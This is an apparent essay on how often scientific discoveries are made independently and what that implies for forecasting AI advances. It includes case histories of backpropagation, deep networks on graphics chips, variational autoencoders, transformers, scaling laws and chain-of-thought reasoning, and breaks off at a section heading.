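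They tried this on 332,518 physics papers and found 18,417 pairs that appeared in the same year and lay closest to each other on the map. They checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations by hand. Thirty-four were independent discoveries whose authors mentioned the other team, 30 came from authors who had published one discovery in two papers, and 16 were neither. So even this better method was right about independent discovery in less than half of the papers checked. It also misses cases where someone made the same discovery a few years later.

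The citation data therefore add little to the case for a long tail. Merton's and Simonton's lists don't depend on citations, but historians probably search hardest for rivals to the most famous discoveries, which could also produce a long tail. The protein data are harder to explain away, because biologists deposit nearly all their structures whether or not anyone becomes famous for them.

### How often somebody else gets there

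Historical lists start from discoveries that people remember. Clancy gathered several studies that start from ordinary research instead, and worked out from each how often two people have the same idea at about the same time.

The oldest is a survey from the spring of 1966, when Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. Sixty-three per cent said yes, including 16% who said it had happened more than once, and 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project. If people were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. That is roughly consistent with the 63% figure, since someone with forty projects at that risk would have a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

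People may misremember being scooped, so the evidence from proteins is more reliable. Structural biologists normally send a finished structure to the Protein Data Bank before they publish it, and the bank usually keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had been working on the same protein, or closely related ones, before either had published. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

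In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter and colleagues used new words as a sign of new ideas. Clancy reports that they found 3,488 technical terms that first appeared in the field between 2007 and 2011 and appeared again in a later year. Of these, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy thinks 2–3% is closer to the truth. A shared word is also rather weak evidence of a shared idea, particularly when both papers borrowed it from the same neighbouring field.

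Bikard's method gives a much lower figure. He searched a medical database of 29.3 million papers for pairs that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same brackets, and found 10,927, which is less than 0.04%. But his program could recognise a pair only if both papers had at least five citations and the full text of three articles citing them together was available. Nobody knows how many papers met these conditions, so Clancy doesn't treat this figure as an estimate of the rate. He does think the true rate on Bikard's definition is well below 3%, unless fewer than 1% of papers met the conditions.

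Patents give the lowest rate. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had applied first. When two applications covered the same invention, the patent office held an interference, a case to decide who had invented it first. It decided 1,329 interferences between 1998 and 2014. Inventors filed about 6.3 million successful applications over roughly the same period, so about 0.02% of them led to an interference. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes this as a rate per year, but it is a share of all applications and leaves out anyone who would have had the idea later.

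To estimate how often people come up with an invention years after someone else, Clancy looked at why patent examiners reject applications. Of 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners later cited about 14% when rejecting someone else's application as not new. Many of those applicants would have narrowed their claims and got a patent anyway. In a separate sample, examiners objected to 56% of applications at some point for lack of novelty, but only 32% of applications failed for any reason. So at most 57% (32/56) of the novelty objections led to a failed application. Applying that share to the 14% gives at most 8% of patents over a decade, or about 0.8% a year.

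Clancy doesn't put much weight on this number because it includes people who copied a patent and tried to get their version past the examiner, and leaves out people who found the patent in a search and gave up. A rule change in 2000 provides some evidence on how often the later applicant could not have known of the earlier invention. The patent office began to publish most applications after 18 months rather than when it granted the patent. Clancy reports that Lück and colleagues found this reduced overlapping applications by 5–15%. So the secrecy of pending applications explains only a small part of the overlap, and most of the later applicants could have learned of the earlier invention by searching.

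The estimates range from 0.02% to about 3% because the researchers counted different things. None of them could count a scientist who was two years from the answer when she read it in a journal and moved to another problem. Forecasters would most want to count her, because she would have made the discovery next.

### From scoops to waiting times

A scoop rate is evidence about timing because it can be used to estimate the hazard rate. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a post on a mathematics blog, gives the simplest version of the argument. In it, researchers conceive of a theorem at time zero and then work on it in isolation, and proofs arrive at random at a constant average rate. Because the rate is constant, the first proof has no effect on when the next one comes, so the chance that a second person proves the theorem in the year after the first is the same as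 the chance that somebody would have proved it in that year if the first person had never lived.

Clancy uses this idea to ask what would happen if the first discoverer gave up. Suppose a project takes a year, and there is a 2–3% chance that somebody else will publish the same result in that time. If that chance stays the same every year, the probability that nobody has published the result after 20 years is 54–67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20).

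He thinks even this may be too optimistic. If the average project takes two years, a scoop rate of 2–3% per project is only about 1–1.5% a year, and the probability that the idea is still missing after 20 years rises to 74–82%. It would be 85% at the 0.8% annual rate from patent rejections, and 98% at 0.1% a year.

These figures depend on a constant hazard rate. Clancy points out that the rate might rise as people fill in the knowledge around a gap, or fall as a field loses interest. The prime number theorem suggests that the rate sometimes rises sharply. Nobody proved it for 37 years after Riemann's paper, and then two people did in 1896. If proofs had arrived at a constant average rate of one every 37 years, the chance of a second within a year of the first would have been less than 3%. One such case could be luck, since mathematicians have worked on a great many old problems and this one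 is famous partly because two people solved it. But a forecaster extrapolating from the 37 years without a proof would have given 1896 about the same chance as any other year.

The calculation also treats all ideas alike, but an average hazard rate may not describe any of them well. Suppose 90% of ideas have a rate of 1% a year and the other 10% have a rate of 16%. The average is 2.5%, in the middle of Clancy's range. After 20 years, people would have found 97% of the ideas with the high rate but only 18% of the others.

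### Seeing in advance that an idea matters

Clancy's example of an important idea has a hazard rate of 10% a year, so the chance that it stays unfound for 20 years is 0.9^20, or 12%, instead of more than half. He chose 10% as an illustration and did not measure it, but it is close to the 13% a year implied by Potter's dates for inventions after 1900, which also come from a list of important inventions.

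There is better evidence that important projects attract more rivals. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a paper on each protein would receive, using only facts available before work began, such as the number of existing papers on the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Many more teams worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations. The most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Because the prediction used only earlier information, the rivalry could not have made these proteins look important.

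Other results agree but are easier to question. Papers on protein structures that more than one team solved received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest, but the duplication itself might have attracted attention. Hagstrom found that scientists with more citations were more likely to report having been beaten to a result, even after accounting for how much they published. Patent examiners also use valuable patents more often than others to reject later applications, though people have more reason to copy valuable patents.

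Clancy concludes that the main trunk of scientific and technical knowledge would grow much the same without any particular person, but that the branches and twigs could easily have been different. He worries about exceptions to this, ideas that prove important only in retrospect. Few people work on them, so if one researcher loses interest, nobody else may take up the idea for a long time, even though it could matter as much as one that fifty teams are pursuing.

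Potter doubts that these ideas are so fragile, since his list contains some of them, but lists of successes tend to make such ideas look less fragile than they are. In the orchard with red and green apples, red apples are 10% of the total but 22% of those people pick. Similarly, an unforeseen idea is more likely to appear in a history of invention if several people had a chance of finding it.

This difference matters more for AI than the average scoop rate does. When every laboratory complains about the same fault in its models, many teams will look for a fix, and one of them will probably find it within a few years. A forecaster can identify the problem, see how many people are working on it and make a reasonable estimate of when it will be solved. But if nobody yet understands why an idea would matter, the forecaster probably won't think to include it.

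Ideas like that can still be predictable as a group. Suppose there are 100 undiscovered ideas whose importance nobody suspects, each with a 1% chance of being found in any given year. Any one of them will probably stay hidden for decades, but the chance that somebody finds at least one in the next year is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A forecaster could then be fairly confident that a surprise was coming soon without knowing which idea it would be. The number 100 is invented, and nobody knows how to estimate the real one, because people have not noticed these ideas.

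### Communities cut off from one another

All these calculations assume that discoverers work independently. *The determinants of parallel invention* (Kang and Bekkers, 2022) tested how far that is true among engineers who write the technical standards for mobile phones. The engineers meet about every two months, and the organisers publish the minutes and attendance lists. Kang and Bekkers matched the records of 77 meetings to 14,510 American patent applications.

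Two patent applications filed after the same meeting were slightly more alike than other pairs. If inventors of both had attended the meeting, the similarity was greater, by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 on which the average pair scored 0.61. A stricter test was whether an examiner had cited one patent as an obstacle to the other, which happened to about one pair in 10,000. The rate was higher by roughly one in 10,000 for pairs that followed the same meeting, and by up to two in 10,000 if the inventors had been there. These increases are small in absolute terms but would double or triple the rate. But engineers who go to the same meeting may already be working on the same problem, and the records cannot show who talked to whom.

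If shared information helps to produce multiples, cutting it off should reduce them. The First World War cut it off for European and American scientists. Clancy describes work by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, who found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that international conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped. The share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85% from its pre-war level.

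Iaria and colleagues then compared paper titles. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to its closest matches from Germany and its allies as to its closest American ones. The similarity to papers from Germany and its allies fell every year during the war, then stopped falling but did not fully recover. If the next discoveries had been obvious to everyone, the two sides should have kept working on much the same things. However, titles show only what people were studying, and wartime governments had their own reasons to change what their scientists studied.

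The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. Borjas and Doran, whose work Clancy also describes, give the example of Andrey Kolmogorov, who began developing important results on probability in the 1930s and built up a school in Moscow over the next four decades. His student Vladimir Arnold founded a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did much less in these subjects than the size of their community would suggest. When the barriers came down, Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked a Soviet mathematician about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years, having already asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

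If scoop rates of 2–3% applied and the United States and the Soviet Union had been completely isolated from each other, Americans would not have known about most Soviet discoveries. Whether this was so is unclear. American mathematicians began citing Soviet papers much more after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the arrival of Soviet mathematicians had a large effect on the job market. But Borjas and Doran found little change in the total number of papers or in how often people cited them. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or that Americans may have found them independently.

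He suggests taking the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that never circulated abroad and counting how many had an American counterpart. This would come closer than any list of famous multiples to measuring how often a second community independently finds an important idea. The dates of the papers in each pair would also show how much later the second discovery came.

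## Case histories: from backpropagation to scaling laws

AI is young enough that many of the people who nearly had an important idea have explained in interviews what stopped them, so its insights are easier to date than most inventions. The five insights below all contributed to today's language models or image generators. Each history gives dates for the same four stages, from prerequisites to wide use.

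### Backpropagation

A neural network's weights are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. To train the network, a developer needs to know how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. The obvious method is to nudge one weight, run the network again and compare the errors, then repeat this for every other weight. NETtalk, a 1980s program that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,629 weights, according to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*. It would need 18,630 runs, one with the original weights and one for each nudge, before a single small adjustment could be made.

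Backpropagation gets all these numbers at once by starting from the error and working backwards. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight and then multiply the result by another. If the input is 1 and the weights are 2 and 3, the middle value is 2 and the output is 6. If the right answer is 5 and the error is half the squared difference, the error is 0.5. At this point the error grows as fast as the output. The output is 2 times the second weight, so the error grows twice as fast as the second weight. The output is also 3 times the middle value, which grows as fast as the first weight, so the error grows three times as fast as the first weight. Lowering each weight by a hundredth of its rate changes the weights to 1.97 and 2.98. The output then falls to about 5.87 and the error to about 0.38.

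In a bigger network, backpropagation repeats the same calculation layer by layer, using the result for each layer to calculate the one before it. According to Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

Backpropagation relies on the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. Control engineers were using close relatives of the method by the early 1960s to plan the best path for a machine, so the prerequisites were in place by about 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, while studying how rounding errors build up over a long calculation. Griewank (2012) recounts in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. Linnainmaa published some of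 the work in English in 1976 but did not promote it as an efficient way to calculate derivatives. In 1982 the mathematician Philip Wolfe was still complaining that people thought derivatives could only be calculated by the slow method.

Several people discovered backpropagation independently. Griewank says that a chemical engineer had the idea about five years before Linnainmaa. Griewank also says that he rediscovered it himself in the summer of 1987, when it was already famous among neural network researchers. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) suggests that the broader technique, automatic differentiation, may be one of the most rediscovered ideas in science.

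Paul Werbos, a Harvard graduate student, applied backpropagation to neural networks around 1971, after trying to turn Freud's notion of psychic energy into equations. Liu, drawing on interviews from the 1990s, writes that Werbos's thesis committee first doubted that the method would work and later called a simplified version too trivial for a doctorate. Werbos asked Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, for support. Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron either fires or doesn't, and that nobody would believe two outsiders contradicting the biologists. Werbos got his doctorate in 1974 by using the method to forecast nationalism, but he did not manage to publish its use in neural networks until the early 1980s.

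The objection about neurons mattered in practice because backpropagation needs units whose output varies smoothly. If a unit's output can only jump from 0 to 1, a small change in a weight usually changes nothing, so there is nothing to pass backwards. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff spent years in the 1960s trying to train two-layer networks with all-or-nothing units, and Widrow later said they would have given their "eye teeth" for backpropagation. Liu offers several explanations for why that generation missed it and puts bad luck first.

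Three groups then reported backpropagation within eight months. David Parker's *Learning-Logic* appeared in February 1985 and Yann LeCun's version in June. In September, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, credited both. The groups had not worked in complete isolation. Parker thanked Widrow for pointing him in the right direction, and David Rumelhart had started from Widrow's learning rule, much as Darwin and Wallace both started from Malthus.

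Rumelhart had worked out backpropagation in 1982. When he described it to Geoffrey Hinton, Hinton argued that it would fail. Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random and which learns by a different rule. Rumelhart prepared slides on backpropagation for a meeting in 1983 but decided at the last minute to talk about something else. After more than a year of trouble with Boltzmann machines, Hinton returned to backpropagation in desperation and asked his students for a volunteer to program it. All of them refused, so he did it himself in a weekend. The weights inside the network looked wrong, and he nearly gave up again before he noticed that the error was zero.

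Minsky later said that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow. They were too slow to train a large network, but a rough calculation suggests that they could have handled the demonstrations of 1985. One of those networks learned to complete short sequences. Judging by its description, it had about 1,150 weights and went through 20 six-step sequences 260 times. At three multiplications per weight per step, that is about 108 million multiplications. The IBM 7094, which Helsinki's computer scientists travelled to Copenhagen to use for heavy jobs, could do roughly 100,000 a second. The multiplications would have taken about 18 minutes, and the whole program perhaps a few hours. After 1970, the main obstacle to a first convincing demonstration therefore seems to have been doubt that the method would work.

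*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made backpropagation famous, and the method spread quickly, particularly in psychology. But machine-learning researchers lost interest when a rival method, the support vector machine, did better at recognizing handwritten digits, as Hinton recalled in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

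The written forecasts were poor. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert gave their "intuitive judgement" that extending simple networks to many layers was "sterile", although they called it an important problem and allowed that somebody might find a powerful theorem. They had identified the right problem but doubted that anyone would solve it. Parker (1985), in *Learning-Logic*, predicted computers that would need no programming and would have the same capabilities as the human mind, and offered readers a diskette of his program for $20. He was right that the method mattered, but he gave no date, and in 1985 his claim would have been hard to distinguish from any other inventor's enthusiasm.

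### Deep networks on graphics chips

A deep network is one with many layers. For pictures, researchers long favoured the convolutional network, which slides the same small filter across the whole image so that it can detect an edge anywhere. Kunihiko Fukushima built a deep one in 1979, and LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989. More than twenty years then passed before most of the field took the design seriously.

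Limited computing power was an obstacle here. Graphics chips do many simple multiplications in parallel because video games must calculate the colours of many pixels at once, and neural networks need the same kind of computation. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* puts the gain in training speed at a factor of 50 or more. Researchers first tried neural networks on these chips in 2004, and convolutional ones by 2006. In 2007, the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, which made its chips much easier to program for other purposes. ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, followed in 2009.

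In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues, in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, trained deep convolutional networks on graphics chips and began winning contests. Their network made fewer mistakes than people did on one set of German traffic signs. The next year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the ImageNet contest, which had 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Their network, AlexNet, missed the right answer in all five of its guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained it for five or six days on two gaming cards, which would have taken about nine months at a fiftieth of the speed.

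Cireşan's team had most of AlexNet's method a year earlier, though AlexNet was larger and added some useful tricks. But the team had no result on ImageNet, the test that computer-vision researchers cared about. They had worked with small pictures and few categories, so a sceptic could still suppose that older methods would win on ordinary photographs. That view was hard to maintain after AlexNet, and deep networks dominated the ImageNet contest from the following year.

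People had partly predicted AlexNet's success in writing. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng wrote that graphics processors might revolutionise deep unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled examples. They were right about the chips, but AlexNet, three years later, learned from labelled examples. Krizhevsky and colleagues then correctly forecast that their results would improve with just faster chips and bigger datasets.

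### The hardware lottery

If graphics chips determined when deep networks would succeed, perhaps chips also determine which ideas succeed at all. Hooker (2020) calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Deep networks are Hooker's main example. Ordinary processors follow complicated instructions well, but they are slow at multiplying the enormous tables of numbers in a network because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Engineers built special machines for AI in the 1980s, but most of them suited programs that reasoned with logical rules, as did LISP and Prolog, the programming languages that AI students had to learn. Chips for neural networks existed too, but had too few buyers to survive. Hooker calls the eventual use of graphics chips a "hardware fluke", because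 engineers had designed them for games.

The fluke matters a good deal to a forecaster. In essays from the early 1980s, Hinton and others argued that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware, correctly describing the missing prerequisite about thirty years before AlexNet. But to predict when that hardware would arrive, they would have had to predict how many people would buy fast graphics cards to play games.

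Hooker's argument explains delays better than it explains discoveries. She dates backpropagation to 1963 (seven years before Linnainmaa's thesis) and blames incompatible hardware for much of the long wait that followed. Her explanation fits the failure to train large networks, but Widrow and Hoff missed backpropagation because they were using the wrong kind of unit, not because of memory traffic.

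Hooker admits that the argument is also hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. She discusses capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to help a program recognise an object from a new angle. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that now dominate AI. If capsule networks never succeed, nobody will be able to tell from the record whether the chips held them back or the idea was not very good.

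According to Hooker, designing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million, and companies build chips for methods they expect to last. This helps forecasters somewhat, because an idea that fits the chips already on order can be shown to work soon, while one that doesn't may have to wait for another generation of hardware or a fluke. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips built for transformers will hold back rivals such as text diffusion, which starts with a whole passage of noise and cleans it up in steps. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence chip design by writing methods for hardware that is not yet widely available, which gives companies a reason to make it.

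### Variational autoencoders

The variational autoencoder is modern AI's closest match to the simultaneous discoveries on Merton's list. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted their paper on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra posted theirs 27 days later, on 16 January 2014. Kingma and Welling noted in a later version of their paper that the other team had worked independently.

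An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The first, the encoder, squeezes a picture into a short list of numbers (the code), and the second, the decoder, tries to rebuild the picture. In the variational kind, the encoder gives a range of plausible codes for each picture, described by an average μ and a spread σ, and the decoder works from a code z drawn at random from that range. Training maximises

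(how well the decoder rebuilds the picture) − (how far the range of codes departs from a standard bell curve)

The second term keeps the codes in a known region. After training, anyone can draw a random code from the bell curve, and the decoder turns it into a new picture that resembles the training data.

The difficulty is the random draw in the middle. Backpropagation needs to know how the error changes when μ or σ changes, and a lottery has no slope. Both teams moved the randomness out of the way. They drew a number ε from a fixed bell curve and calculated

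z = μ + σ × ε

Once ε is drawn, z can be computed from μ and σ by ordinary arithmetic. A change in μ changes z by the same amount, and a change in σ changes z by ε times as much, so the error can be passed back through z to the encoder. A third team, Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, presented the same trick in June 2014 at the same conference as Rezende and colleagues.

It is not obvious why nobody did this sooner, since the prerequisites may have been ready for ten years or more. Hinton, Peter Dayan and others had paired an encoder with a decoder in 1995, in a design called the Helmholtz machine, but trained it by a clumsier procedure. Specialists in simulation had been differentiating through random draws for decades. Kingma and Welling ran their experiments on an ordinary processor, so the work did not depend on graphics chips.

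The closeness of the dates suggests the opposite. If the average wait for such an idea had been ten years at a constant hazard rate, a second team would have had about a 0.7% chance of finding it within 27 days of the first. More likely, the rate had risen sharply not long before. By 2013 deep networks were fashionable, and statisticians had recently worked out how to fit models with hidden variables to very large datasets, a few examples at a time. People who knew both subjects had only just become common. A forecaster might have noticed them, but no written prediction of the method seems to have survived. Researchers were using the method widely within a year or two of the first paper.

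### Attention and the transformer

Before 2017 most language programs were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running memory. Early neural translation systems squeezed the whole sentence into that memory and wrote the translation from it, so they did badly on long sentences. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism they called attention, which let the program look back at every word of the original as it wrote each word of the translation, giving more weight to the relevant ones.

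In its later form, each word gets three lists of numbers: a query (what it is looking for), a key (what it offers) and a value (the information it passes on). The program compares one word's query with every word's key by multiplying the lists together, entry by entry, and adding up the results. This gives each word a score, s. The share of attention that word i receives is

e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

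With scores of 2, 0 and 0, the shares are about 79%, 11% and 11%. The output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

Researchers first added attention to recurrent networks. In June 2016 Ankur Parikh, Oscar Täckström, Dipanjan Das and Jakob Uszkoreit removed the recurrence for one narrow task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and got better results than larger recurrent models. A year later *Attention Is All You Need*, by Ashish Vaswani, Uszkoreit and six others, introduced the transformer. In a transformer the words of a sentence attend to one another, several sets of queries and keys operate in parallel, and extra numbers mark each word's position. Since the model doesn't have to process the words in order, a graphics chip can process a whole training sentence at once. The transformer set a new record for English-to-German translation after three and a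 half days of training on eight chips.

Other researchers were close to the transformer. In 2016, Jianpeng Cheng and colleagues built a model in which the words of a sentence attended to one another, but it was still a recurrent network. Five weeks before the transformer paper, a team at Facebook published a fast translation system that replaced recurrence with convolutions. Researchers in the field knew that processing text word by word left their chips underused, so many capable people were working on the same problem.

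The 2017 transformer used layer normalisation, which keeps a network's numbers in a stable range. Hinton and two colleagues had published that method only in July 2016. Another method might have worked instead, but the transformer in that exact form could hardly have appeared more than eleven months earlier.

Vaswani and colleagues planned to try the Transformer on images, audio and video, so they expected it to be useful beyond translation. They did not predict general-purpose chatbots, and nobody seems to have predicted in 2016 that attention alone would replace recurrence across the field.

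#### What a precursor proves

Schmidhuber gives a much earlier date. He has spent years documenting who did what first in AI, and acknowledges that this can look like a conflict of interest because his own team features prominently. In 1991 he described a network that rapidly rewrites the weights of a second network, and he counts this as a kind of transformer. The mathematics partly supports him. Without the exponentials in the formula above, the output for a query q is the sum of (q·k) × v over all the words. A program can therefore build one table of numbers from the keys and values as it reads, then apply that table to q. The table corresponds to Schmidhuber's rewritten weights.

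akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, accepts much of this history but credits the 2017 paper with something different: a particular combination of attention, position markers, training recipe and chip-friendly layout that worked on real text. The exponentials matter as well, since they let a program concentrate on one word out of thousands.

A similar dispute concerns very deep networks. In May 2015 Schmidhuber's group published highway networks, in which adjustable gates control how much of a layer's input bypasses it. In December a Microsoft team published ResNet, which drops the gates and always adds the input to the output. Schmidhuber describes ResNet as a highway network with its gates held open. This description is fair, but holding the gates open made the network simpler and easier to train, and people adopted ResNet instead of highway networks.

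His claims are good evidence of when an idea was first stated, and they sometimes move that date by decades. They are much weaker evidence of when it was first convincingly demonstrated. He is plainly right that others came before the famous paper on backpropagation, and Hinton agrees. Synced (2020) quotes Hinton as writing that press reports that he invented it are "completely wrong". Liu separates priority, being first, from paternity, being the person others learned from. Linnainmaa has only priority, Rumelhart has only paternity, and Werbos has both. A historian assigning credit may care most about priority, but an idea hardly affects what AI systems can do unless others learn it.

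### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are an insight about how networks improve, and not a new kind of network. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, reported in January 2020 that the loss falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. If N is the number of weights,

loss = (constant / N)^0.076

provided the model has enough data and training. Making it ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a fall of 16%, and the next tenfold increase brings another 16%. Similar rules held for data and for training compute, some of them over a range of more than ten million to one. A company could therefore estimate from cheap experiments how well a very expensive model would predict text.

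Parts of Kaplan's work had appeared earlier in separate papers. In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs fitted curves to small training runs to predict the error of larger ones. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found regular curves of this kind for deep networks in translation, language modelling, speech and images. In September 2019, four months before Kaplan's paper, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues combined the effects of data and model size in one formula and used small models to predict the error of large ones. Kaplan and colleagues added training compute and asked how best to allocate it.

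"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) overestimated how much model size should grow with compute. Its formula implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the figure was closer to 3.2, with the rest of the added compute used to train on more text. Their model with 70 billion weights outperformed one with 280 billion that was trained with the same compute. By then, laboratories had spent two years building models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

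Before 2017, researchers probably lacked the necessary experiments. Seeing a straight trend over many powers of ten requires training networks across that whole range, and few people had the chips to do this or a reason to use them to plot the trend. Hestness and colleagues saw why the result mattered. They wrote in 2017 that such curves could guide decisions about collecting data and designing computers, and that continued growth in computing was important. Their forecast was good, and it came more than two years before the industry acted on it.

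### Waiting for hardware, or for somebody to look

Several of these dates depend on a choice of definition.

| Insight | Prerequisites in place | First stated | Shown to work | Wide use | Main thing missing | Importance predicted in writing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | about 1960 | 1970; early 1970s for neural networks | 1985–86 | late 1980s, and again after 2012 | belief, then computing power | by Parker in 1985; leading critics expected failure |
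| Deep networks on graphics chips | 2007–09 | 2004–06 | 2011–12 | 2013–14 | computing power, data, software | partly, in 2009 |
| Variational autoencoders | unclear, between 1995 and 2012 | December 2013 | December 2013 | 2014–15 | people who knew both subjects | no forecast known |
| Transformer | 2014–16 | 2016–17 (1991 for Schmidhuber) | June 2017 | 2018–19 | a working combination | only in part, by its inventors |
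| Scaling laws | mid-2010s | 1993 for data; 2017 for deep networks | 2017–20 | 2020–22 | large experiments | yes, in 2017 |

Only deep networks on graphics chips clearly fit the pattern in which an idea is published early but becomes practical only when computers are fast enough. This pattern is the easiest to forecast, because the idea is already in print and chip speeds are public. Even so, a forecaster in 1989 would have needed to know how much speed was enough, and nobody knew that until AlexNet.

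The transformer and probably the variational autoencoder arrived soon after they became practical. In 2016, someone following the field closely could have said that a replacement for recurrence was likely within a few years, without knowing whether it would use attention or convolutions. Backpropagation, by contrast, was possible and in print for about fifteen years while some of the field's most able people argued against it. The chance of a successful demonstration in any of those years must have been low, and measuring hardware would not have helped anyone predict when it would rise.

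The waits do look shorter in the later cases. This may be a real change, since AI had far more researchers by 2013 than in 1970, and they read each other's papers within days. But the table can't yet include recent ideas that are still waiting for a demonstration, so it may understate how long recent ideas wait.

### The ideas left out

People have traced the precursors of these five insights only because the insights succeeded. In hindsight, Parikh's paper is an obvious early sign of the transformer, but in June 2016 it was one of many promising papers, most of which led to nothing comparable. To measure how well such signs predict capability jumps, researchers would have to choose papers by how promising they looked at the time and then count how many led to a jump. Histories of successes can't provide that rate because they leave out the promising papers that led to no jump.

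In 1983, Boltzmann machines had an elegant theory, a link to physics and a learning rule that seemed plausible for a brain. Hinton said in the 1990s that they were still the nicest theory he would ever do. A forecaster who interviewed the best-informed people in the field in 1983 would have expected a breakthrough from Boltzmann machines. Those people already knew about backpropagation, but they would probably have said that it got stuck.

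## Case history: how reasoning models were found

The insight behind today's reasoning models is recent enough to date almost month by month. A language model solves harder problems if it writes out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It improves much further if developers let it write at length and reward it for correct final answers. Users noticed the benefit of writing out steps in 2020, and by 2022 researchers were training models on their own successful solutions. But the first convincing demonstration of the whole method came in September 2024. Two other companies matched it within about four months.

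### From a text adventure to a training method

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in the summer of 2020, got most multiplication problems wrong. That July, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, found a way round this by having a fictional character in a conversation work through the problem one step at a time. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, nobody had predicted the trick, and several groups of researchers later rediscovered it. Prompts that worked could be hard to find. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a LessWrong post from that summer, describes almost quitting several times before getting GPT-3 to add up a list.

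Writing out steps helps because a transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces. If it has to answer straight away, it must solve the whole problem within that amount. Writing out steps allows more calculation, and the text already written serves as working memory. Gwern calculates that a model will solve a five-step problem 59% of the time if it gets each step right 90% of the time, but 95% of the time if it gets each step right 99% of the time. Splitting a problem into very easy steps therefore helps a lot, but it helps little if the model is too weak to get even those right. This explanation is probably incomplete. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment in which deleting half of the written steps barely hurt a model's performance.

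In *Show Your Work*, published in late 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad", which made them much better at long addition and at working out what a computer program would do. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google got a similar effect without extra training by putting a few worked examples before each question. PaLM, a larger model that Google announced in April, solved 57% of a set of grade-school word problems with such examples and 18% without them. In May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could often replace the examples.

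Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that Wei's paper came 19 months after GPT-3's, so for a year and a half a released model had been much more capable than people thought. The players had found this out in only about two months, but they shared it on forums, not in journals.

In *STaR* (2022), Eric Zelikman and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on its own written reasoning steps. The model attempted many problems, and they kept the solutions that reached the right answer. For each problem it got wrong, they gave it the answer and asked for steps leading there. They then retrained the model on all these solutions and repeated the process. Nobody had to write or mark the steps, but the method needed a model that already got some answers right. Zelikman's team could not get it started with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, even on arithmetic. It also worked badly on yes-or-no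 questions, because a model can guess the right answer after bad reasoning and then be trained on that reasoning.

By 2023 the evidence seemed to favour checking each step of a solution over checking only the final answer. In May, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. They trained one checking program on judgements like these and another only on whether final answers were correct, then used each to choose the best of 1,860 attempts at every problem. The step checker chose a correct solution 78% of the time and the final-answer checker 72%. The team used the checkers to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The comparison therefore did not test whether rewarding final answers was a worse way to train a model, though a reader could easily have concluded that it was.

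### The demonstration

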